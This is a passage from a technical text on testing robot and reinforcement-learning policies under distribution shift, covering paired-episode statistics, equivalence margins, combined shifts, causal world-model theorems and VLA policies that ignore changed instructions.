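
This is $0.01346/0.84 = 0.0160$ for $b = 0.4$ and $0.0185/0.64 = 0.0289$ for $b = 0.6$. Subtracting 20 times each value from 20 gives returns of 19.68 and 19.42. Under the reversal, the corresponding returns are 19.36 and about 0.1.

Under the reversal, the policy with $b = 0.4$ loses 0.41, with 0.09 due to missing information and 0.32 due to misleading information. The policy with $b = 0.6$ loses 0.31 from missing information and more than 19 from misleading information. Both policies work without the signal, but only the one with $b = 0.4$ still works when the signal is consistently wrong.

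In a real environment, the tester can record the signal during training episodes and play back a recording from a different episode. Shuffling individual readings would also destroy the signal's pattern over time, and a policy with memory might react to that.

The readings have the same spread under the random and the reversed signal only at the first altered step. After that, the reversed signal follows an $X$ that varies more. For $b = 0.4$, the standard deviation of the readings rises from 0.147 to 0.205 under the reversal but stays at 0.147 when the signal is random. The difference in return therefore combines the effect of the signal's wrong sign with that of the larger readings it causes.

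### Comparing actions in frozen states

The tester can measure how much the policy relies on $Z$ by recording states from training episodes, replacing only $Z$ in each, and comparing the policy's new action with the original one. The simulator never carries out the new action, so it doesn't affect later states. If the policy has a memory, the tester also has to restore it to what it was at each recorded state.

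In the linear task, changing a reading from 0.2 to −0.2 changes the action by 0.16 when $b = 0.4$ and by 0.24 when $b = 0.6$. The test correctly shows that the second policy relies on the signal 1.5 times as much as the first. Their returns under the reversal don't show this difference.

*Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) uses this test on a simulated walking robot. It took 252 recorded states and made six separate substitutions in each, such as a constant depth image or an empty memory, for a total of 1,512 extra calls to the policy. For a recorded input $\xi_t$ and a substitution $\mathcal{I}$, it defines the policy's sensitivity as

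$$\Delta_{\mathcal{I}}(t) = \|\pi(\mathcal{I}(\xi_t)) - \pi(\xi_t)\|_\infty,$$

the largest change in any component of the action.

The direction of the change matters as well as its size. For $b = 0.4$, a random signal changes the action in frozen states by 0.083 (root mean square), and a reversed signal with the same sensor noise changes it by 0.086. But over a whole episode the reversal harms performance almost five times as much, because its errors always push $X$ further in the direction it has already moved. A tester should therefore record whether the altered action points towards the goal or away from it.

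Tests on frozen states can't show how much a difference in actions will hurt performance. In *Same World, Different Knowledge*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated drone that plans its flight with a model of its own motion. Four such models had typical prediction errors from 2.6 to 32.8 cm, yet the drone completed 68 or 69 of 100 flights with each. When the researchers gave one of the models a mass 10 percent too high and a thrust 10 percent too low, the drone's success rate fell from 69 to 8 percent, although the drone had not changed. They ran both kinds of test, holding the flight history fixed to measure dependence on an input and flying full episodes to measure its effect on control.

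Policies whose actions differ little on average can also behave very differently. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small policy that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions, four times on the same 200 demonstrations. The four versions differed by about 1 percent in how well they predicted actions in held-out recordings. On the real robot, the arm started moving in 2 of ten attempts with one version, and in 3, 6 and 10 of ten with the others.

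To measure the full effect, the tester has to let the altered policy act. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) restarts from the same initial state and generates new observations as the robot moves, instead of reusing the recorded ones.

### Pairing the episodes

Suppose a policy succeeds in about 80 percent of episodes, and the tester runs 200 separate episodes in each of two conditions. The standard error of the difference between the success rates is

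$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} = 0.04,$$

and the 95 percent interval extends $1.96 \times 0.04 = 0.078$, or about 8 percentage points, either way. An observed drop of 5 points is compatible with a loss of 13 points or a gain of 3.

Using the same starting states and random seeds in both conditions can narrow this interval. When the outcome is success or failure, only pairs whose two runs end differently carry information about the difference. If a share $d$ of $n$ pairs have different outcomes and the success rates differ by $\delta$, the standard error is $\sqrt{(d - \delta^2)/n}$. Unrelated episodes with an 80 percent success rate have different outcomes 32 percent of the time, which gives the same 8 points when $\delta$ is 0. If pairing reduces that share to 10 percent, the interval shrinks to 4.4 points either way. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026)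 reports that detecting a 20-point difference takes 57 matched pairs, fewer than the number of episodes each policy would need in an unpaired test.

The tester can also repeat each scene, but this helps less than adding scenes. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, give the variance of the estimated difference between two robots as

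$$\text{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{2\left[(1-p)\,\sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + B/J\right]}{K}.$$

$K$ is the number of scenes for each robot, $J$ is the number of attempts at each task in a scene, and $p$ is the share of scenes that both robots face. $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ measures how much scenes vary in difficulty, and $B$ measures chance variation between attempts. Repeating attempts reduces only the part of the variance due to chance, and sharing scenes removes the part due to difficulty.

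The same formula applies to one policy under two conditions. Using the same scenes in both conditions narrows the interval from 8 points to 7 when there are 200 scenes with one task and one attempt each, the success rate is 80 percent, and scene difficulty has a standard deviation of 20 points. The formula assumes that a scene's difficulty affects both conditions equally. A shift that makes some scenes much harder and leaves others unchanged violates this assumption, so the tester should calculate the interval from the observed pairs.

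Even with matched seeds, an extra draw for $Z$ changes every later disturbance to $X$ if the simulator draws all its random numbers from one sequence. Giving each variable its own sequence prevents this. The policy may be random too. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that success rates still fluctuated noticeably with the simulator's seeds fixed, because the policy samples its actions.

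Conditions can drift between sessions on real robots. *Mulligan* (2026) cites a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, then in none of 8 from identical starting positions after an unrelated change to the laboratory. *Mulligan* therefore alternates the policies being compared within one session and hides their names from the operator.

Pairing also works for shifts that begin partway through a test. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) run the same trained agent twice with the same seeds, once with a shift from a chosen episode onward and once without. They then subtract the difference in score between the runs before that episode from the difference after it. In a deterministic simulator the earlier difference is zero, so the unshifted run shows what the agent would have scored without the shift.

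### Training runs as the unit of replication

Running more test episodes only makes the estimate for one trained policy more precise. To make a claim about the algorithm, a tester has to train several policies with it and treat each policy as one observation.

The difference is clear in the four SmolVLA policies. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports that they succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of ten attempts, and that the arm started in the same number of attempts for each policy. A laboratory that had trained only one of them could have reported a success rate as low as 10 percent or as high as 70 percent.

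*Beyond Imitation* (2026) shows that repeated tests of one policy can reveal little about training. In two sessions, the same policy succeeded in 2 of 32 attempts, so the reported result is 6.25 percent with a standard deviation of zero. The paper explains that this standard deviation describes variation between test sessions, and that measuring variation between training runs would require more trained policies.

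Suppose the true effect of a shift varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the tester estimates it for five policies with 200 unpaired episodes per condition. The standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2 + 4^2}{5}} = 4.8 \text{ points.}$$

With five policies, the 95 percent interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 and extends about 13 points either way. Unlimited episodes would reduce that only to about 12 points, while ten policies with 200 episodes per condition would reduce it to about 8. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) likewise calculates standard errors from the averages of five trained policies instead of from their 500 episodes.

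Pairing results by seed can help here too. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) trained two kinds of robot policy with the same five seeds. Their success rates averaged 79.0 and 77.9 percent, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.5 points. The first kind did better with every seed, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. The 95 percent interval for the difference is about −0.9 to 3.1 points if the ten results are treated as unrelated, and 0.5 to 1.7 points if the five paired differences are used.

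For the grid of kinds and distances, the tester should calculate the comparison of interest within each trained policy, then its average and interval across policies. With $b = 0.4$, for example, increasing the displacement from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 5.33 to the loss under the hard intervention and 1.92 under the mechanism change, a difference of 3.41. Comparing two separate intervals by eye, or noting that one loss is statistically significant and the other isn't, doesn't test the difference between them.

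### When a difference is small enough to ignore

A test may find no significant loss because it has too few episodes. To call a policy robust, the tester needs an *equivalence margin*, the largest change in performance that would make no practical difference. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends choosing the margin before collecting data and basing it on something concrete, such as a service requirement. If the whole interval for the difference lies within the margin on both sides, the result supports equivalence. Robustness usually requires showing only that the policy hasn't become worse by more than the margin, so only the lower end of the interval matters.

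In *When One Step Is Enough*, Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026) applied this to robot policies that normally refine each action over four to ten steps. They tested whether one step works as well, to within a margin of 3 percentage points in success rate. They counted a comparison as equivalent only if the 90 percent interval for the difference lay entirely within that margin, which is the usual rule for two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level. Of 36 comparisons in simulation, 23 showed equivalence, four favored several steps, two favored one step and seven were inconclusive.

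On a real robot, a policy called π0.5 succeeded in 79.0 percent of 400 attempts with several steps and 78.5 percent with one. The 90 percent interval for the difference ran from −3.0 to 4.0 points, so even this half-point difference wouldn't pass the 3-point rule. The average also hid differences between tasks, since using one step lowered the success rate for closing an oven from 87 to 74 percent but raised it for opening the oven from 63 to 73 percent. An average over the cells of the grid can hide losses in the same way, so a tester should apply the margin to each cell.

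With a success rate of 80 percent and no observed difference, a 90 percent interval fits inside a 3-point margin after about 960 unpaired episodes per condition. If the episodes are paired and 10 percent of pairs disagree, about 300 pairs are enough. A tester would want more episodes, because even equivalent conditions usually produce some observed difference. These figures apply to one trained policy, so a claim about the algorithm needs an interval across training runs.

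### Testing whether combined shifts do extra damage

Once the grid has measured shifts separately, the tester can ask whether two together do more damage than their separate effects predict. This requires four conditions: neither shift, each shift alone, and both. If $S_0$, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_{12}$ are the success rates, the departure from simple addition is

$$I_{\text{add}} = S_{12} - S_1 - S_2 + S_0.$$

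A negative value means that the two shifts together reduce performance more than predicted from their separate effects. Suppose the policy succeeds in 90 percent of episodes without a shift, 70 percent with a new camera position and 60 percent with a weaker motor. Adding the losses of 20 and 30 points gives a predicted success rate of 40 percent under both shifts. Multiplying the shares of performance retained gives $90 \times (70/90) \times (60/90) = 46.7$ percent. If the policy actually succeeds in 44 percent of episodes, it does better than the additive prediction but worse than the multiplicative one, so the tester has to choose the rule in advance.

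Estimating this difference also takes more data because it combines four success rates. With 200 unpaired episodes per condition and success rates near 80 percent, its 95 percent confidence interval extends about 11 percentage points either way.

In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) compared single and combined shifts on the same starting states. They tested six robot policies on 40 simulated tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. They altered the camera, the lighting, the robot's starting position, the image quality, the robot's response to commands, and the wording of the instruction. Each policy faced 400 matched setups at each of three severities. In every setup, it attempted the task under each change alone and once under all six together, with each change set to the same value in both cases.

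They compare three quantities. $S_{\text{indep}}$ is the product of the six separate success rates. $S_{\text{conj}}$ is the share of setups in which the policy succeeds under every single change, and $S_{\text{sim}}$ is the success rate with all six at once. The total difference splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{sim}} - S_{\text{indep}} = (S_{\text{conj}} - S_{\text{indep}}) + (S_{\text{sim}} - S_{\text{conj}}).$$

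The first bracket shows whether the separate changes tend to cause failures in the same setups. The second compares results on the combined test with the same setups' results under single changes. It can be close to zero even when many individual results change, so Sawada and Kasahara also count *emergent failures*, where the policy passes all six single tests but fails the combined one, and *compensated successes*, where it fails at least one single test but passes the combined one.

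| Policy and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Net difference, with 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA, mild | 16.5% | 12.5% | −4.0 (−10.0 to 2.3) |
| OpenVLA-OFT, medium | 13.5% | 13.8% | 0.3 (−6.0 to 6.5) |
| π0.5, medium | 20.3% | 13.3% | −7.0 (−13.5 to −0.5) |
| VLA-JEPA, medium | 22.8% | 11.8% | −11.0 (−19.5 to −2.8) |

More than a quarter of OpenVLA-OFT's results changed, although the two totals were almost identical. At mild severity, three quarters of VLA-JEPA's failures in the combined test were emergent.

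Random action choice complicates these counts because a policy must avoid a chance failure six times to pass all the single tests, but only once to pass the combined test. If a policy failed 5 percent of episodes at random whatever the tester changed, it would pass all six single tests in 74 percent of setups and the combined test in 95 percent. Many setups would then count as compensated successes even though no change had compensated for another. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for the three policies that choose actions randomly, and the rates of emergent failure and compensated success changed by less than 3 percentage points. But purely random failures would also produce stable rates. Running each unaltered setup seven times, and treating six runs as the single tests and the seventh as the combined test, would show how many emergent failures and compensated successes to expect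 by chance.

The net difference for π0.5 at medium severity shrank from −7 to −3 points in the repeat. Across the six policies and three severities, 10 of the 18 original intervals excluded zero, so combined performance often differed from what the single tests suggested. The results concern one trained version of each policy, and a test with all six changes can't show which pair or trio caused a failure. Policies with very low success rates, such as PredVLA, which succeeded in at most 1.2 percent of the combined tests, also have little room for additional failures.

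### VLA-GAUGE's severe combinations

In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 12 robot policies under harsher combinations. They first tried each of 268 settings of individual factors, such as the amount of action noise or the camera position, on 18 scenarios with two reference policies. The size of the change greatly affected performance. When the robot started in a different position, the reference policies kept between 13.6 and 89.0 percent of their normal performance, depending on the setting.

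Xiao and colleagues then used the same two policies to select three combinations that severely reduced performance without bringing both policies to zero. They tested all 12 policies on these combinations in 270 scenarios, with 50 attempts per scenario and shared random seeds. The table gives the average share of normal performance that the policies retained.

| Categories of change | Number of factors | Performance retained |
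|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 | 16.5% |
| Control, spatial | 4 | 8.5% |
| Control, spatial, visual | 8 | 2.9% |

The decline doesn't show that the changes reinforce one another. The number of factors rises with the number of categories, and more changes would normally do more damage even if their effects only added up. Xiao and colleagues also chose the combinations for their severity. To test whether the combined damage exceeds the sum of the separate effects, they would have to run each factor alone, at the same setting and in the same 270 scenarios. The single-factor tests used only 18 scenarios and two policies, so they don't allow that comparison.

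In these results, a policy's ranking depends on which factors are combined. X-VLA retained 52.4 percent of its performance under the two control changes, the most of any policy, but only 3.5 percent under the combination of four factors. GR00T1.5 retained 14.1 percent under the two control changes and 17.6 percent under the four factors. Under the eight factors, it retained the most of any policy, 7.7 percent.

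### Choosing informative trials on a real robot

A full grid quickly becomes laborious when a person has to reset the scene. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to learn more from fewer trials. They fine-tuned the robot policy π0 on three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and putting a block in a covered pot. They then varied the object's position on the table, the table height and the camera viewpoint, and ran every feasible combination once, 2,331 trials in total.

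Liao and colleagues' method starts with 30 randomly chosen trials and fits a statistical model that predicts the policy's score in each untested condition. It then repeatedly selects a trial expected to reduce the model's uncertainty and updates the model with the result. With a budget of 100 trials, the method typically matched the best accuracy of random selection with 20 to 40 fewer trials. They simulated this selection on results they had already collected, so the savings don't account for any extra time spent changing the table or camera between trials.

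They also found that losses from different factors roughly added up. For instance, changing both the camera and the table height lowered the average score by about the sum of the losses from changing each alone. Sawada and Kasahara's results are less orderly, but the studies aren't directly comparable. Liao and colleagues averaged a partial-progress score over many conditions, which could hide opposite changes in individual scenes. They also varied three factors instead of six, and the new table height was a fairly mild change because it lay between two heights used in training.

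In a comparison of hard interventions and mechanism changes, active selection would be most useful for finding where performance starts to collapse, such as the strength of reversal at which errors begin to grow. The tester can then place the grid's distances around that point and run new, paired episodes in every cell. The exploratory trials shouldn't count towards the cell averages, because they were selected for being informative and don't represent each condition evenly.

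## What a pass or a failure shows

A policy tested under both kinds of shift can pass both, fail only the hard interventions, fail only the mechanism changes, or fail both. The outcome depends as much on the values the tester chose as on the policy.

In the linear task, one policy can produce all four. An example is the policy that gives the signal a weight of $b = 0.6$, if a return within 0.5 of the best policy's 19.80 counts as a pass.

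| Hard intervention | Mechanism change | Returns | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | Weakened to $0.8X$ | 19.69 and 19.72 | Passes both |
| Fixed at 0.8 | Weakened to $0.8X$ | about 0.6 and 19.72 | Fails only the hard intervention |
| Fixed at 0 | Reversed | 19.69 and about 0.1 | Fails only the mechanism change |
| Fixed at 0.8 | Reversed | about 0.6 and about 0.1 | Fails both |

### Explanations that each pattern leaves open

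A policy that passes both kinds of test may ignore the signal, or it may use the signal but have faced only mild changes, as in the first row. A policy with memory could detect that the signal no longer agrees with the position and stop relying on it. A policy trained on many versions of the simulator may have already encountered similar changes. The edit may also have failed to take effect. Replacing $Z$ in recorded states helps show whether the policy ignores the signal, because a policy that does will choose the same action as before.

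When only the hard interventions cause failures, the policy may need the information that the signal carried, which is reasonable if the variable is a real position sensor and not a shortcut. But the fixed value may also be the problem. A reading of 0.8 is more than five standard deviations from the signal's training average, and a neural network can respond erratically to any input that unusual. When random draws replace the signal instead, the policy with $b = 0.6$ still earns 19.42, so the fixed value causes nearly all of the drop in performance here. Or the policy may have memory and work out the new meaning of a reversed signal during the episode, which it can't do with a stuck signal.

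If a policy fails only the mechanism changes, the altered signal probably misled it. Passing the interventions doesn't show that the policy can do without the signal in general. Suppose training included occasional sensor failures in which the reading dropped to exactly 0. The policy could learn to use only $X$ when the signal is exactly 0 and to use the signal otherwise. It would pass an intervention that sets the signal to 0 but might fail one that sets it to 0.1.

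A policy that fails both tests may rely heavily on the signal, but the task may also have become much harder, or the policy may break down whenever anything looks unfamiliar. Training a reference policy in the altered environment helps check whether the task has become harder. To check for a general breakdown, the tester can make an equally large change to something unrelated to success, such as the color of a wall. If the policy fails that test too, it may not rely on the signal in particular.

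### A policy that ignores the signal

The policy $A_t = -X_t$ passes every possible test on $Z$. Its only parameter is the weight on $X$, and it contains no information about what produces $Z$. It would act the same way if $X$ caused $Z$, if $Z$ came from a random number generator, or if there were no $Z$ at all. Passing these tests is therefore no evidence that a policy represents causal structure.

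Caron and colleagues' causal agent did infer a causal model during training, but its steady return with the signal fixed at 0 doesn't show that. An ordinary agent that never received the signal would presumably have been just as steady.

Tests on $Z$ also don't show how a policy handles changes in the dynamics or the reward. The policy that ignores the signal still fails if the actuator is wired backwards. If the reward instead peaks at $X = 0.5$, this policy still holds $X$ near 0. Its average squared distance from the new target is $0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26$, so its return is $20 \times (1 - 0.26) = 14.80$, compared with 19.80 for a policy that aims for 0.5.

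### When low regret requires a causal model

Passing a far larger set of tests does imply something about what an agent has learned. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes some variables, makes a decision $D$ and receives a utility $U$. The shifts are local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone, and mixtures, which pick one of several local interventions at random with given probabilities. For each shift $\sigma$ the agent supplies a policy $\pi_\sigma$, and its regret is never more than $\delta$:

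$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta \quad \text{for every } \sigma.$$

They prove three theorems about such agents:

1. If $\delta = 0$, the policies determine the complete causal model of every variable that influences the utility, including which variable causes which.
2. If $\delta$ is above 0, the policies determine an approximate model. The error in each conditional probability is at most $\gamma(\delta)$, which is 0 at $\delta = 0$ and grows linearly while the regret is small. The approximate model may leave out weak causal links.
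3. In the other direction, someone who has a causal model with small errors can use it to find policies whose regret grows linearly with those errors.

The first two hold for "almost all" tasks. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of another variable without changing anyone's expected utility.

The result covers variables the agent never sees. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects hidden diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

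### Reading a probability from a change of decision

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches its decision. Ceriscioli and Mohan work through a small case in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. An agent bets on whether a hidden variable $A$ is 0 or 1, and receives 1 if it is right. $A$ is 0 with probability 0.7 when another variable, $B$, is 0, and with probability 0.1 when $B = 1$. An investigator knows the payoffs but not these probabilities or whether $B$ affects $A$, and can only ask how the agent would bet under each shift.

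Under do(B = 0) the best bet is 0, and under do(A = 1) it is 1. Now mix the two, applying the first with probability $q$ and the second with probability $1 - q$. The expected payoffs are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{bet on 0:} \quad & 0.7q \\
\text{bet on 1:} \quad & 0.3q + (1 - q) = 1 - 0.7q.
\end{aligned}
$$

They are equal at $q = 1/1.4 = 5/7$. The investigator, who doesn't know the probability $p$ that $A = 0$, tries many values of $q$ and sees the agent switch at about 5/7. The switch comes at $q = 1/(2p)$, so $p = 0.7$.

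Repeating this with do(B = 1) and do(A = 0) puts the switch at 5/9, so $A$ is now 1 with probability 0.9. Setting $B$ to different values has changed the distribution of $A$, so the investigator has learned, without observing either variable, that $B$ affects $A$.

An agent that can lose up to $\delta$ may switch too early or too late, at any point where the two payoffs differ by no more than $\delta$, so the investigator's estimate of $p$ lies between $0.7/(1+\delta)$ and $0.7/(1-\delta)$. This range is 0.667 to 0.737 for $\delta = 0.05$ and 0.636 to 0.778 for $\delta = 0.1$. Doubling the regret roughly doubles the largest error, from 0.037 to 0.078. If $B$ changed the probability by only 0.02, the investigator could not reliably detect the link from either agent's bets.

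### How far the theorems reach

The investigator learns from changes in the agent's decision, so the method needs tasks where the best decision changes. Richens and Everitt explicitly assume that no single policy is best under every distribution of the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan point out that if one policy is always best, an agent can be robust without any causal model. In the linear task, one policy is best under all shifts that affect only the signal, so an agent that uses it never switches and the investigator learns nothing from it.

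The theorems also concern an agent that knows which shift has occurred and can choose a policy to suit it. This makes them stronger in one respect, because adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so an agent that adapts without being told must have at least as much knowledge. But few testers have an agent they can query for a policy suited to each shift. They usually have one trained policy and its score in a handful of environments.

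Testing a handful of shifts falls far short of what Richens and Everitt's proof requires. A grid with two kinds of shift at four distances has only eight cells. A variable with $k$ possible values has $k^k$ local interventions, which is 4 for a true-or-false variable and ten billion for a sensor with ten possible readings. Ten true-or-false variables allow $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations before counting mixtures of interventions. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts still requires some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

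The most serious restriction for control is that the decision must not affect the part of the environment that determines the utility. Classifying a photograph meets this condition because the label doesn't change what is in the picture, but pushing a block violates it. Richens and Everitt thought this assumption mainly simplified the proofs. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since extended the result to tasks where actions change the environment, including partially observable ones.

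The extension also has demanding assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop version requires the best policy for every mixture of local interventions, the exact utility function, and the mechanisms of all variables that the decision directly affects. When a robot pushes a block, the push directly affects the block's next position, so the investigator would have to know how pushes move the block before using the agent to learn about the rest of the environment.

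These results show that an agent needs a causal model to achieve low regret. They don't imply that a failed test is evidence that the agent lacks one, because an agent with an accurate model can still have high regret if it plans badly.

Robustness is hard to learn from one environment because the data may not show which variable causes which. Suppose a program predicts a disease from a symptom and has seen only how often the two occur together. Those frequencies generally fit both causal directions, but the two directions imply different predictions after some shifts. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden in the learning problem. Without further data or assumptions that settle the direction, more training on the same frequencies cannot guarantee low regret under all of those shifts.

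### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping group, deals with agents that act over many steps. It keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal instead. The policy receives a goal as an input, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing either of two such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's probability of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible for every goal up to depth $n$.

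They prove that such a policy determines the probability $P$ of every transition between states, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the largest possible error is 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. For rare transitions, the error can be larger relative to the probability. When the probability is 0.01, the largest possible error at depth 101 is 0.015, which exceeds the probability, so the agent need not have learned that the transition can happen.

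The proof again uses a choice between two options. Suppose a block sometimes slips when the robot pushes it from a certain position. The investigator has the robot move left or right, then make that push ten times. The robot succeeds if it moved left and the block slips at most $k$ times, or if it moved right and the block slips more than $k$ times. If the chance of a slip is 0.3, the best first move is right for $k = 2$ and left for $k = 3$. From this switch in the robot's first move, the investigator can infer that about 3 slips in ten are typical.

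Richens and colleagues assume a finite environment with fixed dynamics, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the complete state and never chooses actions at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions, although agents that choose at random must have a $\delta$ below one half. An agent therefore can't avoid learning the environment by acting randomly.

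The result depends on goals that require looking ahead, because an agent that only has to bring about the right state on its next step can do so perfectly without revealing any transition probability. For longer goals, the result is more robust in practice than the theorem suggests. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the theoretical bound useless, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

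This result doesn't cover a policy trained for one reward, like those in the lever-and-door experiment. It also has little bearing on tests on the signal, even for an agent that can pursue any goal. Transition probabilities describe how one time step leads to the next, and they generally don't determine whether $X_t$ causes $Z_t$ or the reverse within a step. An agent can plan perfectly in its training environment without knowing the causal direction, but it needs to know once someone intervenes on one of the variables. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. So a robot could carry out hundreds of different instructions in the laboratory where it trained and still fail when a signal reverses.

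An agent's behavior in familiar environments is a limited guide to what it will do in new ones, even if we assume that a world model guides its actions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) make this assumption in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* and derive bounds on what the agent will do in an environment where nobody has observed it. The bounds are a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioral data alone, so narrowing them requires other information.

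### Bounds that cover untested cases

An evaluator who already has a causal model can calculate the worst case over a whole class of shifts. Wang and colleagues do this for decision rules such as classifiers. They define the problem as finding

$$\max_{\mathcal{N}' \in \mathcal{I}} P_{\mathcal{N}'}(e),$$

the highest probability of an error $e$ under any intervention in a stated set $\mathcal{I}$. The set can include fixing a variable, changing the function that produces it, and giving it new causes.

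In the main example, an insurance company predicts whether a claim will have high medical costs from the customer's age, driving history and type of car. Customers may try to get a lower premium by hiding past accidents or choosing a different car. They may also choose a car with more or less cushioning, a feature the classifier doesn't see. The table gives guaranteed upper limits, as percentages of all cases.

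| What customers can change | High costs that the rule misses | All high costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| Driving history | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Type of car | 5.7 | 10.0 |
| Cushioning | 6.1 | 12.9 |
| All three | 13.9 | 13.9 |

The second column helps to explain the first. A false driving history doesn't make accidents more expensive, but the classifier predicts low costs for everyone whose history is blank, so customers who can alter their history can always fool it. Cushioning isn't an input, so it can't fool the classifier, but it raises the number of missed cases by making high costs more common. Similarly, a control policy can fail more often because the policy is worse or because the task is harder.

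Wang and colleagues find the upper limit by combining the causal model and the decision rule into one large network of additions and multiplications that outputs the probability of an error. Their algorithm adds up the contributions from each value of a variable, but for variables that someone may alter, it takes only the largest contribution, as if an adversary had chosen that value. A second algorithm searches for a damaging intervention by changing one conditional distribution at a time. The error probability under the intervention it finds is a lower limit on the worst case.

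The two limits can be very close. For one set of about $10^{36}$ interventions on six variables of the insurance model, they are 32.75 and 34.33 percent. Each takes at most a few seconds to compute once the network is built. No test suite could sample that many interventions or show that it had found the worst one.

This guarantee requires knowledge that testers of learned policies seldom have. The causal model must be complete, with exact probabilities and variables that take a limited number of values. The evaluator must also express the decision rule as a logical circuit and list every mechanism that might change. Wang and colleagues leave uncertainty about the probabilities to later work. A missing causal link or an overlooked mechanism can invalidate the guarantee even when the calculation is correct.

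Their rules also make a single prediction, whereas a policy in a closed loop affects its own later inputs. Ceriscioli and Mohan's planning framework can evaluate sequences of actions under specified shifts, but it too starts from a known causal model.

The linear task is simple enough for a closed-loop guarantee. Suppose we know only that the signal stays between −0.8 and 0.8, and it may be stuck, reversed, or under the control of an adversary who watches $X$. For the policy with $b = 0.4$, substituting the action into the equation for $X$ gives

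$$X_{t+1} = 0.4\,(X_t - Z_t) + \varepsilon_{X,t}.$$

Let $r$ be the largest root-mean-square distance of $X$ from 0 that any such signal can sustain. The root-mean-square of $X_t - Z_t$ is then at most $r + 0.8$, and the new disturbance adds a variance of 0.01, so

$$r^2 \le 0.16\,(r + 0.8)^2 + 0.01.$$

The largest $r$ that satisfies this is 0.549. The limits on $X$ can only bring it closer to 0, so the long-run return is at least $20 - 20 \times 0.549^2$, or about 13.98. Fixing the signal at 0.8 gives 14.07. The worst signal in this range therefore gives a return between 13.98 and 14.07, so the test at 0.8 came within about 0.09 of the worst case.

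The calculation uses the policy's exact weights, the equation for $X$ and the size of the disturbances. For $b = 0.6$ it gives an $r$ above 1, which is uninformative because $X$ can't exceed 1 anyway. A failed proof like this doesn't establish that the policy fails, but here the tests show that it does.

### Information that doesn't reach the action

A policy can contain the right information and still not act on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction. They kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to name a different object that the robot could see and reach. In causal terms, this is a hard intervention on the instruction.

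LIBERO-Object is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot picks up household objects. With the original instructions, the four policies tested on it succeeded in 98 to 100 percent of attempts. When the instruction named a different object, they still went for the original one in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of attempts and for the newly named one in 0.5 to 13.0 percent. Two of the policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, did much the same on real robots, where they went for the named object in 10.8 and 4.2 percent of attempts. In the training data, the scene alone was probably enough to identify the object to pick up, so the policies could learn the tasks with little use of the instruction.

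The policies still processed language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success rate on the original tasks fell from 98.2 to 64.9 percent. On another set, LIBERO-Goal, it fell from 98.0 to 11.7 percent.

Jiang and colleagues then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Their accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because they used the activity associated with the instruction's own words, but it still rules out the explanation that the network had lost the object's name by that stage.

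Other measurements suggest that the name had little influence on the action. By a measure based on the network's attention, the instruction contributed 25.6 to 27.9 percent of the input to π0.5's action generator on LIBERO, and only 9.7 percent on the real robot. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but the activity for the new name stayed focused on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked that up. Training on the robot tasks had also made the network's internal activity vary more with the scene and less with the named object.

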